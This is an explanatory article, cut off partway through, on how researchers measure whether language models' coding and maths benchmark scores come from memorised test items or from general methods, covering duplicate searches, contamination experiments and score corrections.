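# How much of a language model's coding and mathematics is memorised: the tests and what they show

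## What it means to have memorised an answer or learned a method

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and that people now use to write programs and solve mathematical problems. Researchers measure how well a model does this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. GSM8K, for example, contains school-level arithmetic word problems, and MBPP contains short Python programming tasks. Most benchmarks are public, and developers gather much of their training data from the public web, so the training data may include the problems that researchers later use to test the model. A correct answer can then come from a method that works on any problem of that kind, from a stored copy of the solution, or from a mixture of the two, and the answer may look the same in each case.

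### How test items get into the training data

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. Developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each next token in the text more probable. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and recipe for every stage of one training process at the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then used 100 billion tokens for "midtraining", on text chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and a further 50 to 100 billion to teach the models to handle long documents.

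Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a checker tests whether the program passes its tests or the final number is correct, and the algorithm makes the answers that score well more probable.

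Test items can enter the training data at any of these stages. A web crawl can pick up the benchmark's own page or a forum thread about one of its problems. The later datasets are smaller and full of problems with solutions, as benchmarks are. In reinforcement learning, an item can appear as a question with an answer key but no worked solution. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected the error, which outsiders could find only because the data was open. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this stage as largely overlooked and argues that existing detection methods fail there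 because the training objective is different.

### Exposure, memorisation and reliance

People who say that a model "memorised the benchmark" may mean any of three things. Exposure means that a test item, or something equivalent to it, was in the training data. It is called contamination when the item belongs to a test later used to score the model. Memorisation means that the model has stored a specific training item, so that it does better on that item than it would have without training on it. Reliance means that the test score depended on the stored item. Evidence for one of these is often wrongly treated as evidence for the next.

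A model can train on a test question and later forget it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions into the training data of small models. When the amount of data followed the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb, about 20 tokens for each weight, four copies of each question raised the accuracy of a model with 774 million weights by about 15 percentage points. But a smaller model that trained on up to 144 copies, and then on five times the Chinchilla amount of text without the questions, lost all of the advantage it had gained. Many current models train on well over the Chinchilla amount.

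A single exposure has an even smaller effect. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion weights, and inserted one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 matched pairs. One exposure to a new document made its tokens about 2% more probable on average. Even with an ideal comparison model, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

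However, the effect of seeing test problems in pretraining may return after it has faded. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests near the start of 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as matching models trained without the copies. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on separate, clean problems, the contaminated models again scored higher, by more than 2 percentage points in nearly every case. The exact size of these gaps is uncertain, because they are small and the error bars leave out variation between training runs. Still, equal scores after pretraining are weak evidence that a model stored nothing from the tests.

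A model can also memorise an answer without relying on it, most clearly when it has stored a solution to a problem it would have solved anyway. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured memorisation and reliance separately in BERT, an early and small language model, using film reviews with sentiment labels. They defined memorisation as the model's advantage in filling in the labels of reviews from its pretraining data, and reliance (which they call exploitation) as its advantage on those reviews after fine-tuning for the task. In one setting, memorisation was 15% and reliance was under 1%. When the reviews came early in pretraining, reliance exceeded measured memorisation, which suggests that their test missed some of the memorisation.

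### The difference an item makes

What one would like to know is how the model would have done without the item. Feldman proposed a definition along these lines for image classifiers, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a practical way to estimate it, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried it over to text. For an item x and a measure of performance M:

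mem(x) = (average of M on x, over models trained with x) − (average of M on x, over models trained without x)

The averages are taken over random choices of the other training data and over the randomness of training itself. For M, Zhang and colleagues used the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly, so the difference between the averages measures memorisation. If M is instead whether the model solves the benchmark problem, the difference measures reliance.

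Comparing models trained with and without a particular document takes a lot of compute, because the models also differ by chance, and those differences swamp the document's effect. Feldman and Zhang estimated that leaving out each of 50,000 examples in turn would take millions of training runs, so they trained many models on random subsets of the data instead. Each example is then present for some models and absent for others, and the same set of models serves for every example. Zhang and colleagues still needed 400 models per dataset, each tiny by present standards. Banaei and colleagues needed only one new midtraining run, because they assigned documents at random and could average over thousands of them, but this gives a reliable average, not a reliable figure for any one document.

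### Extraction asks an easier question

Most published figures on memorisation use a measure that takes less computation because it needs no second model. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with k tokens of context if it directly follows some k-token passage in the training data and the model, given that passage and always choosing the most probable next token, produces the string exactly. For example, if the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

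A string can meet this definition because the model memorised it or because the string is common enough to predict. Carlini and colleagues used a rough control to check for this. GPT-Neo, which was trained on the dataset they sampled, completed 40% of their sample, which leaned towards heavily repeated text. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on other data, completed 6%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) uses a stricter test, which checks whether the model also gives the ending a high probability after unrelated openings, as it might give "John Doe" after many sentences that call for a name. By that criterion, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label memorised were consistent with the ending simply being common. The two results do not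 contradict each other, because they come from different models and samples, but both show that an extraction rate needs a baseline.

Failing to extract a text from a model is only weak evidence that the model has not memorised it. Carlini and colleagues found that the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 33% of the sequences they tested when given 50 tokens of context, and 65% when given 450. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in that one model's training data had extra texts inserted at random. The probabilities that the models assigned to Wikipedia passages showed memorisation of passages inserted four times, but verbatim extraction did not detect any until passages had been inserted sixteen times.

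An example with invented numbers shows how the measures compare. Suppose a benchmark has three problems, all in the training data. For each problem, someone trains twenty models with it and twenty without it.

| Problem | Success rate with it | Success rate without it | Difference | Does the published solution come out word for word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure contest problem with one trick | 90% | 20% | 70 points | No |
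| Standard binary search | 100% | 95% | 5 points | Yes |
| Hard geometry problem | 10% | 10% | 0 points | No |

Every problem was in the training data. The average score is 67% with this exposure and 42% without it, so contamination accounts for 25 points, nearly all from the contest problem. Extraction tests, which check whether a model can reproduce a problem's text, flag binary search, even though exposure to that problem hardly changed the score. They miss the contest problem because the models retained the trick but not the wording.

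In the binary search row, the difference is near zero even if the program is memorised word for word, because models trained "without" that item still trained on many other copies of binary search. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in news articles. Among articles with near-copies in the data, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). Extraction rates, by contrast, rise with repetition. For code, it therefore makes sense to treat an item and all its copies as one unit, but finding every copy is hard. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted the exact text of every sequence that a model could complete, retrained from scratch, and found that the new model still completed about 40% of them. A model retrained without partial matches either completed about 1%. Both filters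 can miss semantic duplicates, which pose the same task in other words.

### Five things a model might do with binary search

Deleting every copy of an algorithm as common as this one also deletes the idea. The question then becomes whether the model could do without the method, rather than whether it relies on a text.

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list. It looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats with what is left; a list of 1,000 entries takes at most ten looks. A model might do any of the following, in rising order of how far it goes beyond a stored text:

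1. Repeat one known program. The model prints the textbook function, down to the variable names.
2. Fill in a template. It writes the function in a different language, or for a list that runs from largest to smallest. The skeleton is stored and the details are new.
3. Carry out the steps on new input. Given the list 3, 8, 12, 19, 27, 31, 44 and the target 31, it names the entries that the search visits: 19, then 31.
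4. Adapt the steps to a changed problem. Someone cuts the list and swaps the parts, giving 27, 31, 44, 3, 8, 12, 19. Ordinary binary search now misses 31. But at least one side of the middle is always in order, and a search that checks which side that is can still discard half the list each time.
5. Find the idea unaided. A model whose training data contained no binary search, and no description of it, arrives at repeated halving.

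How to classify a success depends on the training data as much as on the output. The cut-and-swapped list is a common interview question, so a model can appear to adapt to it by repeating another known program. A model that succeeds at a harder task may also fail at an easier one, such as when it writes a correct function and then makes a mistake tracing the steps by hand. Researchers can't test the last of the five on an ordinary model, because the idea appears throughout its training data. They first have to remove the knowledge, for instance by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest.

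### A stored method can be a general one

Generalisation means success on items the model was not trained on, by a method that carries over to them. A model can do this with a memorised method, although people often treat memorisation and generalisation as mutually exclusive. The important distinction is between storing the answer to one item and storing a procedure that works for many. For example, a model that has stored a binary search program letter for letter has a procedure that works on any sorted list, even though it has not memorised the results for new lists. Similarly, a pupil who learned long division by rote can divide numbers they have never seen before.

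Models can memorise answers without learning a method that works on other problems. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on hundreds of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, until they scored near the ceiling. The models scored almost zero when the problems were reworded or given new numbers. Models of that size cannot do competition mathematics anyway, so there was little method for them to learn. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues found that training on one copy of a question raised accuracy on three benchmarks, but accuracy on questions they had left out from the same benchmarks rose little or not at all.

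Other experiments, however, suggest that memorising examples can help a model with new ones. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. Their explanation is that rare cases together make up much of the world, and a classifier that has stored one example of a rare kind can recognise the next. This evidence comes from images and may apply only partly to unusual programming tricks. Kocyigit and Yildirim found something similar, though, in language models exposed to leaked test items before further training. After fine-tuning, this exposure helped only on the leaked tests, but after reinforcement learning, the same exposure also improved results on related tests that had not leaked.

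Spiesberger and colleagues describe a case between memorising an answer and learning a method, which they call shallow generalisation. The gains reach unseen items of the same test but not related tests. Anyone who claims that a model "generalises" therefore has to state how far from the training items the success extends.

### What each test needs

Retraining a model with and without an item directly tests whether its answer depends on having seen that item. Few people outside the developers can do this, and even developers can rarely afford it for the largest models. All other tests are substitutes, and testers usually choose among them based on what they can access.

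| Test | What the tester needs | What it bears on most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with and without the item | Training data and the means to train | Memorisation or reliance, depending on the measure |
| Search the training data | Training data | Exposure |
| Infer membership from probabilities | Output probabilities, and ideally a similar model trained without the item | Exposure |
| Extract the text | The ability to ask questions, and a copy of the text | Memorisation of wording |
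| Set fresh tasks | The ability to ask questions, and tasks absent from the training data | Generalisation |
| Alter old tasks | The ability to ask questions | Reliance on the original wording, numbers or premises |
| Unlearn a method | Weights | Whether the model can manage without it |
| Look inside the network | Weights, plus training data to trace an answer to its sources | How the model produces the answer |

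## Searching the training data and measuring what duplicates do to scores

When developers publish a model's training data, anyone can search it for test items. A search can miss items that appear in another form, and even a complete search shows only which items were in the data, not how much they raised the model's score. To measure that effect, researchers add copies of test items to training data and compare the resulting scores.

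### From matching words to matching tasks

A thorough search has four steps, which run from cheap and literal to expensive and flexible.

1. Match runs of text. A program cuts each test item into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and looks up each run in the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. For GPT-4, it looked for shared strings of 50 characters.
2. Hash for near-duplicates. Two texts with a few edited words still share most of their runs. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. Comparing every pair of texts directly would take too long, so a method called MinHash reduces each text to a short list of numbers. The share of numbers on which two lists agree estimates the Jaccard similarity, and a typical filter removes texts above 0.8.
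3. Compare embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are: cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|). The search keeps the training texts with the highest values for each test item.
4. Ask a judge. Two texts can have similar embeddings because they share a topic, so a language model reads each candidate pair and decides whether the training text poses the same task. People then check a sample of its decisions.

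Most developers report filtering only for matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published filtering methods for nine models or model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every method the developers named compares strings, and the lengths they gave were 10 to 20 words. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions filtering by meaning, and it gives no details.

Item 297 of MBPP shows what string matching misses. The task is to flatten a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The benchmark's solution takes elements from the right-hand end, puts any inner list on a stack of lists still to be unpacked, and reverses the result at the end. In Olmo 3's midtraining data, Spiesberger and colleagues found a program for the same task that works from left to right and calls itself on each inner list. The variable names differ, and the two programs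 share only fragments such as "if isinstance(", far short of 13 words or 50 characters. But a model that has learned either program can solve the item.

### What the search of Olmo 3's data found

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 GB of text, comprising a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and all of its post-training data. They searched this text for items from four benchmarks, MBPP, ZebraLogic, CodeForces (programming contest problems) and MuSR (long murder mysteries in which the model has to pick the killer from two suspects). For each MBPP and CodeForces item, they took 100 candidates per dataset from the most similar 0.1% of texts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the pairs, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those it flagged.

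Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate, while MuSR had none. The search also found the exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles mentioned earlier, which covered at least 70% of the larger puzzles.

The ZebraLogic leak may have had little effect on Olmo 3's score. The model's reported score on the test rose from 18% to 28.4% during preference tuning, where Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies, and then to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, where they did find copies. They think the copies probably caused the second rise. But reinforcement learning also trains reasoning in general, and the score had just risen by more without any leak, so these results aren't enough to tell whether the copies were the cause.

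They then ran published filters on the semantic duplicates. The best single filter, GPT-4's 50-character match, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. A developer can therefore report a clean result from a standard filter while most of the semantic duplicates remain in the training data. These figures don't measure how the filters perform on raw web text, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and presumably removed many of the easy cases.

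How much the 100% and 76% mean depends on what counts as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of their confirmed pairs by type:

| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
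| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Some of these pairs are clear duplicates. MBPP asks for the volume of a sphere, and the training data contains a one-line C function that computes it. Other pairs require an extra step. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, while the problem it is paired with asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same algorithm solves both, but only once the solver thinks of counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. Contest problems often test small insights of this kind.

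A test problem copied in the training data may not come with a usable solution. In one CodeForces example, the training text restates the problem almost exactly, but the accompanying program tries every substring. The contest allows strings of 200,000 letters, which have about 20 billion substrings, so the program would be far too slow.

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 pairs they labelled by hand and found errors in both directions. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that pose the same task. Among pairs where the test problem is a special case or part of the training problem, it missed 30.4% for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

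Spiesberger and colleagues describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds, because the judge misses more duplicates than it falsely identifies and they searched only part of the data. This is less certain for CodeForces.

The 75.9% figure counts a problem as duplicated if any of its 100 closest matches is judged a duplicate, so one wrong judgement is enough to miscount a problem. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, independently, 63% of problems with no duplicate would appear to have one. A check on 190 pairs is too small to rule out that error rate, although the second judge should catch some of the errors. Counting only the closest match is more cautious, and gives duplicates for 28.4% of CodeForces problems and about 90% of MBPP problems, so the MBPP finding holds under both measures.

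### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues tested what duplicates do to scores by splitting three of the benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, which has 7 billion weights, on duplicates of the items in one half (the seen half) and tested it on the original items of both halves. If scores improve only on the seen half, the model has memorised items, but if they also improve on the unseen half, it has learned something that carries over.

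They generated the semantic duplicates with other language models. For MuSR, they kept all or most of a mystery's logical structure and generated a new story around it. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded each task and wrote different Python solutions. Opus 4.5 also wrote the worked reasoning for fine-tuning. As a control, they tested each fine-tuned model on a related benchmark: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in percent.

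| Benchmark and training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (most altered) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates (reworded) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
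| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points, and by the same amount on both halves of the benchmark, so memorising particular stories can't explain the gain. The topic alone can't explain it either, because fine-tuning on the most similar training texts that were not duplicates added less than 3 points.

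Part of the gain may come from the worked reasoning. Training on exact duplicates brought Olmo 3 to 87.1% on MuSR when Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6%, wrote the reasoning, and to 82.5% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, wrote it. In both cases Olmo 3 scored slightly below the model that wrote the reasoning, as one would expect if it was learning from a better solver how to approach murder mysteries. A web page that gives only a problem and its answer might help much less.

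The other two benchmarks gave less consistent results. On MBPP, exact duplicates mostly helped the seen half, while semantic duplicates helped both, though the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half is only about 1.5 times its standard error. On ZebraLogic, rewording the puzzles had almost no effect, and combining rewording with shuffled clues and swapped categories lowered accuracy to about 28%. Exact duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half, but many of those "unseen" puzzles had leaked into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

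A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. For a given MBPP item, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were true duplicates, or 4 in 10,000 training examples. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 seen items. After ten passes through the data, scores on the unseen half were 10 to 11 points higher than in a clean run: 62.4% against 51.0% for Olmo 3, 68.9% against 59.0% for Qwen3, and 74.7% against 63.3% for Qwen3.5.

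The Olmo 3 result is the weakest of the three. There was no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse. The amount of duplication was also based on MBPP, whose exercises are among the most common in programming, whereas the search had found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if a reasoning test were as widely duplicated as beginner's Python exercises.

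Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the generalisation is shallow, because the gains mostly did not extend to the control tests. But the controls are too weak to support much of a conclusion, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard for an improvement to show. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the only control that is both similar to its benchmark and not too hard for the model, and its score rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates. The evidence that gains extend to unseen items of the same test is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they don't extend to other tests.

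### Thousands of copies of one test

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment on much smaller models, with 34 million to 344 million weights. They trained the models from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the data. The test set has 5,000 problems with written solutions, about 1.4 million tokens. Each model trained on 20 tokens per weight, and the copies replaced other text, so the total amount of training stayed the same. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data, and 3,162 copies made up about 64%.

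In a check before the models were scored, a widely used scoring program marked only about 70% of the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions correct. The cause was a bug that the program's developers have since fixed, so older MATH scores may depend on which version produced them.

The models solved almost none of the problems when the training data held ten copies or fewer. At around 100 copies, accuracy rose sharply towards the maximum. Accuracy on the reworded and renumbered problems stayed between 0% and 0.04%, whatever the number of copies.

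A reworded problem has the same answer as the original, so a model could have solved it from memory if the wording had not mattered. The collapse in scores on reworded problems therefore shows that these models could recall a solution only when they got the exact text. A renumbered problem needs a new calculation, and the model with no copies in its training data also scored 0% on those. The models were too small to do any competition mathematics, and because of this floor effect the test can't show whether the copies improved their reasoning.

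Accuracy is a coarse measure, so Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct token. They fitted a scaling law for each number of copies R:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

C is the amount of computation used in training. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so E is the loss that remains however much computation is used. Without copies, E was 3.594, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 36 equally likely tokens. With 316 copies, it was 0.0347. Nearly all models trained on even one copy reached a loss below 3.594. If the fitted curve holds at every scale, no amount of training on the clean data would lower the loss as much as including one copy.

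That condition is a strong one, because the curve comes from five small models. The fit also uses only problems from the leaked test. One copy of MATH gives a model 5,000 examples of competition solutions, which would make similar text easier to predict even if the model remembered no particular problem. The lower loss also didn't lead to correct answers until the training data contained far more copies.

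Schaeffer and colleagues also tested what weakens the memorised answers:

- **Fresh data.** Further training on new text lowered the loss on MATH for clean models and raised it for heavily contaminated ones. The number of copies at which more training began to hurt fell from 32 for the smallest model to 1 for a model with 93 million weights.
- **Fine-tuning.** Training on MATH's separate practice problems helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, and raised the test loss of those that had seen more. Loss on renumbered problems usually fell at the same time, so the models were learning the subject while forgetting the stored solutions. A score that drops after sensible fine-tuning can therefore be a sign of earlier contamination.
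- **Temperature.** This setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At 0, the model always picks the most probable one. Raising it to 1 roughly halved the accuracy of lightly contaminated models, but cut that of models with 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40.
- **Solution length.** For the largest model with 316 copies, the same change in temperature lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

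Length matters because a model reciting a solution has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it completes 100 tokens 37% of the time and 400 tokens 2% of the time. With heavy contamination, however, each token makes the next one easier to recall. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at position t roughly follows E + A · t^(−α). If E is near zero and α is above 1, the total loss stays finite, so the model has a fair chance of reciting a solution of any length. A higher temperature lowers the effective α and breaks the recitation.

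### Why the results differ

Schaeffer and colleagues altered items that the model had trained on and found that its recall failed as soon as the wording changed. Spiesberger and colleagues tested separate items from the same benchmark and found that gains spread to them. The two tests measure different things, but the models also differed in ways that affect the outcome.

The model's initial ability probably matters most. Olmo 3 could already solve two thirds of the MuSR mysteries, where guessing would solve half, so it had abilities that examples could improve. The small models had no such ability in competition mathematics. The form of the answer also matters, since naming one of two suspects is easier than writing a full solution.

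Model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues inserted test questions during the pretraining of models with up to 8 billion weights, about the size of Olmo 3, and saw little or no improvement on questions they had left out. The training stage and the material are more likely explanations. The duplicates in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments came late in training and made up at least 5% of the fine-tuning examples, and in the first experiment they included worked reasoning. Wei and colleagues scattered plain test items through hundreds of billions of tokens of web text.

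Pretraining on many different problems can teach a model some of the method for solving them, whereas Schaeffer's models, trained on many copies of the same problems, learned to recite. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replaced 0.09% of a 1.5-billion-weight model's pretraining data with synthetic school-level mathematics problems. The model became much better at new problems of this kind, and slightly better at problems that needed more steps than any in its training data.

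A model can memorise the items it has seen and also improve on those it hasn't. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen models on exact copies at their "natural" rate, accuracy on the seen half reached 99% to 100%, which is close to complete memorisation. Accuracy on the unseen half was also 7 to 12 points higher than that of the clean models.

### Dose, order and forgetting

How much a leaked test question raises a model's score depends on the number of copies, the size of the model, and how much other text it trains on. Bordt and colleagues varied all three. With 7 billion tokens of training data, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 points in a model with 124 million weights and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. Training on more data reduced the gain. In the smaller model, twelve copies raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data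 and gave no measurable gain at fifteen times that amount.

Larger models also forget, but only after training on more text. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo model with 7 billion weights and trained it on four copies of four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then resumed its normal training, and 87% of the gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining steps. A model with 1 billion weights followed almost the same forgetting curve with about a sixth of the text, in proportion to its size.

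Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, partly causes this forgetting. Each later step multiplies an early step's contribution by (1 − γλ), where γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. From this, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo 7B the first 40%. In their experiments, forgetting happened faster than the formula predicts, but it required new text. When they kept training on the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained.

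A model still doesn't fully forget test questions that recur throughout its training. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model on seven times the Chinchilla amount of data and spread the copies across the whole run. Four copies raised the score by only about 1 point, but 144 copies raised it by 19. Bordt and colleagues had also found the largest effect for questions that recurred at even intervals.

These results come from multiple-choice tests, so they may not apply exactly to code or long solutions. Still, they suggest that when a duplicate appears in training matters as much as whether it appears. A few copies early in pretraining may have little lasting effect, although Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments show that some of the effect can return after post-training. Duplicates in the post-training data are followed by less new text to weaken their effect, and Spiesberger and colleagues found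 CodeForces duplicates in both the supervised fine-tuning and the preference data.

### Duplicates as teaching material

One can object that most of these duplicates are ordinary teaching material. Flattening a list and finding the even numbers in it are standard exercises, and any corpus that includes Python lessons will contain them many times. A student who practised such exercises before an exam has not cheated. On this view, the finding that all of MBPP has duplicates shows only that Olmo 3's training data covers elementary programming.

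Duplicates undermine an MBPP score as evidence that a model can solve problems unlike those it has trained on, but not as evidence that it can write common functions, because users will ask for the same functions. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably aim to cover all common tasks in training, but argue that developers who do so should say so when they interpret the scores.

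Better control tests would help show whether training on duplicates improves a model's programming beyond the test they match. Practice on MBPP-like tasks also raised the HumanEval score, so the model learned something about programming that applied beyond MBPP. But a control test can't show how much Olmo 3's original MBPP score depended on the duplicates already in its data. Measuring that would require removing them and training the model again.

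The nearest substitute is to compare scores across problems. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two large public training corpora for solutions to MBPP and HumanEval. Models did much better on problems with similar solutions in their training data, and the difficulty and length of the problems did not account for the difference. This suggests that exposure to similar solutions raises scores, but difficulty is hard to measure separately from familiarity. Among the CodeForces problems, the easier ones were also more likely to have duplicates.

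### Correcting the score

Deleting contaminated items and recalculating the score gives an accurate result only if those items are about as hard as the rest. Suppose a test has 100 problems and 30 of them leaked. The model solves all 30, along with 49 of the other 70, for a score of 79%. Without the leaked problems, its score is 70%. Its true score would be 55% if the leaked problems were hard and it would otherwise have solved only 6 of them, or 76% if they were easy and it would have solved 27 anyway. Since easier CodeForces problems have more duplicates, deleting the duplicated problems would probably make a model look worse than it is.

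Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a correction that takes this into account:

corrected score = average over all items of [p · c + (1 − p) · y]

Here p is the probability that the item leaked, c is the probability that the model would have solved it without the leak, and y is 1 if the model solved it and 0 if not. Items keep their actual result unless they probably leaked, in which case they get an estimate instead. To estimate p, the developer deliberately inserts some test items into the training data and observes how the model's output probabilities differ on them. Other language models help to estimate c by showing how hard each item is.

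In simulations with the Hubble models, this combined estimate was often the most accurate, especially under heavy contamination, and ten inserted items could be enough to calibrate p. The methods for estimating p did little better than chance when contamination was light, with only one copy of an item, but were almost always right with 64 or more copies.

Wei, Li and colleagues also deliberately leave uncorrected any gain that leaked items produce on other items, because they count it as generalisation. Spiesberger and colleagues treat the same gain as a reason to distrust the score.

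## Testing for exposure when the training data is closed

Many developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to infer exposure from a model's behaviour. They can show the model part of a benchmark item and check whether it produces the rest, or measure the probability it assigns to the item's text. Either result means little without a floor, which is the score a model would get with no exposure.

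### Completing a question from its first words

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a family of Alibaba models that does unusually well on mathematics. They cut off each benchmark question after 80%, 60% or 40% of its text and had the model continue it, always choosing the most probable next token. They recorded how often the model reproduced the missing text exactly (the completion rate) and how often its continuation contained the correct answer to the full question (the partial-prompt accuracy).

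One question in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Thousands of questions could start that way. Given those words, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then worked out the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, produced a different question, about divisors.

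The table gives completion rates in percent. LiveMathBench, in the version used here, dates from May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5.

| Model | MATH-500, 80% shown | MATH-500, 60% shown | MATH-500, 40% shown | LiveMathBench, 80% shown | LiveMathBench, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 | 21.2 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0 |
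| Qwen3-14B-Base | 56.4 | 43.6 | 27.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B (after post-training) | 24.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0 |

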